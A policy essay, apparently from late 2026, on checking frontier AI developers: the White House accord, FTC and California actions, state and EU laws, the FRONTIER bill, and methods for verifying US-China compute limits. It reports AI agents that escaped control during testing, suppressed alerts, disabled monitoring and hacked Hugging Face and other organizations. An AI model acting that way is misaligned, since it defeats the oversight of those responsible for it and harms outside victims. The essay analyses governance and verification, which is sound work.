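If the accord binds only morally, its effect depends largely on whether Trump would shame a company that ignored it, and he has already intervened on behalf of one signatory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 as its board reportedly prepared to remove him, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly. Whether or not Huang should have returned, the accord relies on independent directors to police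 each company, and Trump had just pressured one company's directors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and says plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Rivals who agree to slow down for safety can look like a cartel. A law that required the same precautions of everyone would remove much of the antitrust risk, because the companies would no longer need to agree on them among themselves.

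### The federal investigation

Existing law can sometimes make a voluntary promise binding. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company may be deceiving customers if it tells them that an independent auditor checks its models when none does.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, a power no embedded evaluator has. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" that keeps out competitors. David Sacks has the same worry about regulatory capture, and the FTC is a sensible agency to examine it because it handles both deception and competition.

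The FTC usually acts after the harm is done. For a first deception, it generally has to obtain an order and can fine the company only for breaking that order. It also needs a promise definite enough to break. A company that says it "will aim" to hold a meeting hasn't deceived anyone if the meeting doesn't happen, so companies may promise less to avoid an FTC case.

Ferguson, who is investigating the companies, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. His two roles are in tension because the force is meant to help the companies succeed.

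### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also enforce general laws, and they don't answer to the president. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco. His 2025 agreement with the foundation governs OpenAI's restructuring.

Bonta's complaint makes two main claims, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that its conduct endangers the community at large, because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises deceived the public, which would break California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI chose to test models it knew were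 dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations during tests, but it does little to rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people. A court can judge that charge by comparing what the company said about its controls with its own records.

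The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court had tested any of the allegations in Bonta's complaint when he filed it.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is negligible for a company its size. If it counted ten million misled users, OpenAI would owe $25 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, and he wants a judge to order better monitoring and more secure testing. The order probably matters most, because it would make OpenAI's safety practices legal duties that the company couldn't change on its own.

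The suit could also produce evidence. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI for information, but according to the complaint, the company provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which is how Murati's account of Altman became public in the Musk case.

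Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Voluntary openness will always have this problem, and the usual remedy is a law that also makes it illegal to withhold such information.

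### What state and European laws require

Several states now have such laws. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

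SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The law therefore works mainly by producing information that journalists, investors and prosecutors can use.

Neither law makes a company hire an outside auditor. Illinois was the first state to require this. Under its SB 315, an independent auditor must check every year, starting in 2028, whether a developer has complied with its safeguards. California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026, and Crowell & Moring describes the state's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. This should help with a gap in both Illinois's law and the accord, because requiring an auditor does little good if anyone can claim to be one.

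If a company writes its own safety framework, a compliance audit can still miss the main problem, because the auditor checks whether the company followed the framework, not whether the framework was any good. Anthropic could have passed such an audit in January 2026, when its framework included a promise to pause, and again in March, when the framework no longer did.

The European Union lets a public body judge AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can require access to a model so that it or independent experts it appoints can evaluate it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's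 courts. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

But the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some of them ran on a model the company hadn't released, so the Commission couldn't have used its strongest power in time.

### The FRONTIER bill

A bill before Congress would cover even models that developers use only internally. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. Its requirements would depend on a developer's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The company and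 its auditor couldn't own a stake in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model.

The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organization. The Commerce Department would license these organizations, which would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether the company had followed them.

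A verifier would have a right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed for its work. It would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a finding before officials read it. The company could redact trade secrets from the public version, but if officials thought it had cut too much, the Commerce Department would review the cuts within 30 days. No outside body had that role when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

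The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that failed at Enron and in Gujarat. The bill tries to correct this by revoking a verifier's license if the models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. A verifier would therefore be safer reporting bad news than keeping quiet, whereas at Andersen the expert who objected lost his place on the account. The government could also order an extra assessment to check the findings. These are good ideas, though the threat of losing a license will be weaker if only two or three organizations can do the work.

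The bill's standard is less convincing. It counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes on a literal reading. Most people would want better odds, especially if the benefits went mainly to the developer.

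Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses people to judge the risk instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this kind of verification, also supports it, but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". As introduced, the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a model only if it poses an imminent risk of, broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Madison's worry about an absolute veto applies here, since officials will seldom be sure that the danger is that great and that close.

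In July, Demis Hassabis suggested a different design, a standards body for AI modeled on FINRA. With a single body, companies can't shop around for a lenient verifier, but competing verifiers may improve their methods faster. The accord's regular meetings give the industry part of what Hassabis proposed, without compulsory membership or oversight by a public agency like the SEC.

| | Who checks | Access | Penalty | Power to stop a release |
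|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor and a board committee, both chosen by the company | By agreement with the company | None | None outside the company |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | State offices; in Illinois also independent auditors from 2028 | Published frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Up to $1 million a violation under California's SB 53 | None under SB 53 |
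| EU AI Act | The European Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | Documents and the model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FRONTIER bill, as introduced | Third-party auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |

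OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. Its support may be sincere, and the bill would apply to its rivals too. But OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become the national standard. Legislators need the companies' knowledge, but they should still ask which duties the companies argued against.

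*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote possible in December. Instead, the bill is being revised, and on November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would expand verification and let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom asked for. She had not released the full text by the end of November. A new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

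### Who checks the government

Officials who can stop a model can also abuse that power, and they work largely out of public view. The White House has kept its framework for the voluntary vetting of models confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president to publish it.

The FRONTIER bill handles this problem more carefully than most proposals. The secretary's first order would expire within 45 days. To extend it, the secretary would have to make a written finding, publish it with any necessary redactions, and renew it every 90 days based on current facts. Congress would receive each order within three days. No official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe by any other route, and a developer could sue one who tried.

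This has two weaknesses. One is that a court couldn't review the first order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional, so a company could lose 45 days to a bad decision. That seems tolerable if the alternative is a catastrophe. The bigger weakness is that the limit on the president applies only to actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so a White House that wanted to punish a company could give a different reason, such as export control.

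States are a further check on Washington, and the Trump administration has been trying to weaken it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that developers need "a central source of approval" and could never obtain 50 separate approvals (Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He is right that only Congress or the courts can do that, but pressure can work without a ruling. In May 2026, while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced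 its AI law with one that Butler's group says dropped important safety and testing requirements.

Congress could override the states, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum and allow stricter state laws.

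The industry objects that companies could still face 50 sets of rules under a floor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says conflicting requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is good for most AI laws but weak for this bill, because its audits apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a related proposal to block state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A floor also keeps something like Madison's double security, since Illinois could go on requiring better verifiers if a future commerce secretary licensed weak ones.

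Bonta's suit would probably survive either version of the bill, because both leave in place laws that apply to every business, such as those on nuisance and deception.

Legislatures can investigate as well as pass laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to examine both the AI companies and their ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey has suggested there will be many subpoenas. Some of this will be partisan, and the chairs may lose interest when their own party holds the presidency. Madison would not have minded much, because a subpoena gets the same documents whether the senator behind it is ambitious or disinterested.

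## Checking an agreement on AI development between states

Congress can subpoena OpenAI's records, but not those of a developer in Beijing. If the United States and China agreed to restrain AI development, each would need another way to check whether the other was complying.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without telling the other first. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running nonstop would need about 116 days to reach the limit. To catch an unannounced run, inspectors would have to know where a country's chips are and what they have been computing. They would also have to know whether the country has undeclared data centres, since Iraq's bomb programme went unnoticed at undeclared sites.

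### Finding the chips

Only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced AI chips. A government could therefore record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and make owners report every sale. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made this kind of register one part of a design for verifying rules on training, and much of the later research builds on that design. (Chinchilla was an AI model from DeepMind.)

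Manufacturers already keep the sales records that a register would start from, but they lose track of many chips after the first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which might be enough for the run in the example if someone could bring them together. American records would also miss the chips that China makes for itself, so a complete register would need China's factories to take part. China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

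Software can also estimate where a chip is. If a server sends the chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away, because signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and the message and reply each have to make the trip. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. An owner can evade the check by disconnecting the chip, but when a registered chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to ask where it is.

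Unregistered chips still need electricity. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment, and the research group Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the power of the largest data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* classes methods like this as "national technical means", which need little or no access to the suspected country. They are the most mature methods available, because governments have watched each other's missile bases this way for decades.

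A site's power use sets an upper limit on how much it can compute, but doesn't show what it computes. A data centre that answers customers' questions all day may use as much electricity as one that trains a new model. Splitting 100,000 chips evenly across 100 sites would also make them much harder to spot, since each site would draw only about 1.4 megawatts.

### What the chips have been computing

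Shavit proposes that chips keep a record of their work. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip and copy whatever part of a model was in its memory. The software would then calculate a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the copy would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash. Inspectors would need only the hash, so the developer would keep the copy.

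Later the developer has to account for each hash with a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Because the same data and settings should produce almost the same model again, a checker could rerun a few short stretches of the training and see whether each one leads from one saved version to the next. Rerunning all of it would take as much computation as the original run. If the transcript is genuine, it also shows how much computation the developer used.

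Shavit presented this as a design with open problems, and some of them are serious. Training never repeats exactly, partly because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic, and a cheat could try to hide a false step within that variation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which some of the inventors of the underlying technique helped write, described ways to fake the records with little computation. Chipmakers would also have to add the recording software and stop owners from replacing it.

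### Why 300 chips can be enough

A government that owns a chip can take it apart and tamper with it, so inspectors have to examine some chips by hand, though not all of them. Suppose a country has registered ten million chips and 1% of them took part in a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them took part is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. A sample of 300 would also be enough for a country with 100 million chips, as long as 1% of them were involved.

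The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves, or the owner could offer them only chips that would pass. They would check that each chip matches its number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. A government that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could send the chips to a neutral site instead.

If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days of a prohibited run, about 5% of the chips used in it won't have taken one. That lowers the chance of detection only from 95% to 94%. A snapshot from early in a run also doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, so states worried about runs of 10²⁷ operations would have to set the limit at half that.

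Large training runs are easiest to catch because they use more chips. For a country with ten million H100s, Shavit calculates that about 6,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. For a run a hundred times larger, 58 checks would be enough. He estimates that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

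### How a state could beat the sample

If the forbidden run used only unregistered chips, inspectors could examine all ten million registered chips and find nothing. If half its chips were unregistered, the chance of catching the run with 300 checks would fall to 78%. Shavit's design leaves some chips unmonitored because scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and he found no simple way for a chip to distinguish that work from training. In 2023, hundreds of thousands of older chips already lacked the necessary security features, and buyers have since received millions more chips without the recording system he describes.

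Companies could also split a training run among themselves. Suppose ten companies own a million chips each, and one company would need 10% of its chips to do the whole run alone. Checking 30 of those million chips would catch it with a probability of 96%. If a government made all ten companies take part, each would need only 1% of its chips, and the same check at one company would catch the run only 26% of the time. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one pool, which requires every government involved to open every company to inspection.

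Unreliable records similarly weaken the checks. If inspectors recognise a forged record only one time in ten, 300 checks have a 26% chance of exposing the run. Making 3,000 checks would raise the chance back to 95%, but only if the chance of detecting each forgery were independent of the others. It would not be, because a state with one good method of forgery would use it on every chip.

States have good reason to use several kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six approaches. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But Baker and colleagues say that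 engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concludes that states could verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. The two conclusions are compatible, since a method that needs no scientific breakthrough can still take years to build and install.

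### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and ask the staff about their work. This kind of inspection is familiar, but it requires the host's permission, and nobody has trained an international team to do it for AI.

Whistleblowers can reveal undeclared sites. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a separate 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. But harsh punishment of one informer, such as Vanunu's 18 years in prison, may deter all the others at once. States could offer informers money and asylum, though rewards for accusing a rival country will also attract false reports, which inspectors would need the right to investigate.

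### Slow networks and scattered chips

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they constantly exchange results, whereas answering a customer's question takes far fewer chips. States could therefore limit how fast some groups of chips exchange data with others, which would make large training runs impractical but let companies keep running their models. Shavit mentions such a limit as a possible condition for exempting chips from monitoring, though inspectors would need a way to confirm how the owner had connected them.

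A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each stored in two bytes, would take about 4.4 hours to send over a link that carries one gigabit a second. If the chips had to send all the parameters after every 30-second training step, training would take too long to be practical.

But researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately and synchronise only about once every 500 steps. With that method, the chips in the example could train for 4.2 hours between transfers, and the limit would only about double the length of the run. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model on machines across three continents. Training that model took less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in the example, so it is weak evidence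 that the largest runs could work this way.

Distributed training would help a cheating state mainly by letting it use smaller undeclared sites. It wouldn't by itself protect registered chips from sampling, because each chip would still take snapshots wherever it was.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of the individual chips. Inspectors would have far fewer points to watch, but they would still have to make sure that nobody carried data in or out on a hard drive.

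### A limit that gets out of date

A fixed limit on computation would soon become much less effective. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the model in the example with one eighth of the computation, using 12,500 chips instead of 100,000. The usual 300 checks would then have a 31% chance of catching the developer.

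Shavit argues that the models society most needs time to prepare for will probably be those near the frontier, and that these will keep using enough chips for inspectors to detect. This is reasonable if the danger comes from new abilities, but less reassuring for an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing a pathogen, because training a model with that ability takes fewer chips every year. States could keep lowering the threshold for inspection, but inspectors would then have to check more chips and disturb more harmless projects.

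States would also have to agree on what computation counts towards the limit. A developer could stop training just below it and resume a month later under another name, or use a huge amount of computation to have an old model write training material for a new one. A sensible rule would count all the computation that went into the final model.

States might try to limit the research that makes training more efficient. Research experiments can be far smaller than a frontier training run, so they would leave inspectors much less to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states could check limits on such research, and acknowledges that work on verification could also help people evade it.

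Detecting a violation late has limited value, whatever limit the agreement sets, because once a forbidden model exists, its owners can copy it without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary hardware. Inspectors could look for training runs still in progress by setting a lower threshold for inspection, but they would have to carry out more checks.

### Confirming a fact without learning the model

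A training transcript contains a developer's data, its methods and the model itself, which are what a rival government would most like to steal. Inspectors therefore have to confirm how much computation a run used without learning how to repeat it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, points out that a scheme that works for road traffic totals may be impractical for state secrets.

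One solution is to rerun parts of the transcript on a sealed computer that reports only whether the developer kept the rule. The developer would hand over hashes of the transcript beforehand so that it couldn't swap in a different one. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a comparable device for plutonium from nuclear warheads between 1996 and 2002. It was meant to show a pass or a fail while hiding the measurements, but inspectors never used it under a treaty.

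With AI, it is hard for states to agree on who should build the computer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Shavit also worries that a chipmaker could help a developer in its own country cheat by writing software that secretly stops recording. A method that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust would therefore be valuable. Cryptography can in principle prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the calculation, but Shavit judged the existing techniques too inefficient for the largest models.

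Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make agreements credible without exposing secrets. Even with such tools, a rival could learn from a register alone how much computing power a country has and where to bomb that computing power. A government may accept this in exchange for the same information about its rival, as the Americans and Soviets did when they exchanged lists of their missiles.

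### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and their governments started a new dialogue in September 2026, but the agreements announced since then include none of these checks. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the two governments said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The passages from the two official statements printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain nothing about inspections or any other verification.

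Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had already led a first exchange in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The paper reported in November that the two governments had confirmed the next exchange for the 27th. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This promise appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and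 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be harder to verify than a limit on computation, because an inspector could confirm that a weapon has a button for a human operator, but not that the operator will have time to think or that a software update won't remove the need to press it.

The incident channel is more practical, although it too relies on each government to report honestly. Unlike a secret training run, an incident has a victim, who can often notice it and provide a check. Hugging Face did this when it disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, China might well notice, and an early call from Washington could help persuade it that the attack was an accident.

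The planned US-China channel for sharing information about AI incidents depends on companies reporting those incidents to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should also set deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. Reporting would then be obligatory, but someone would still have to establish that a government had concealed an incident.

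Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The dispute over chips makes a treaty even less likely. Shavit suggested that if the United States and China could agree on and verify permitted uses for advanced chips, the United States might ease its export controls, which would give China a strong reason to admit inspectors. Instead, a new American rule further restricting China's access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

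The two governments could still start with a much smaller step, such as exchanging lists of their data centres above 100 megawatts. They could check most of the entries by satellite, and no company would have to reveal anything about its models. If a large site were missing from one government's list, the other could ask about it in the dialogue.
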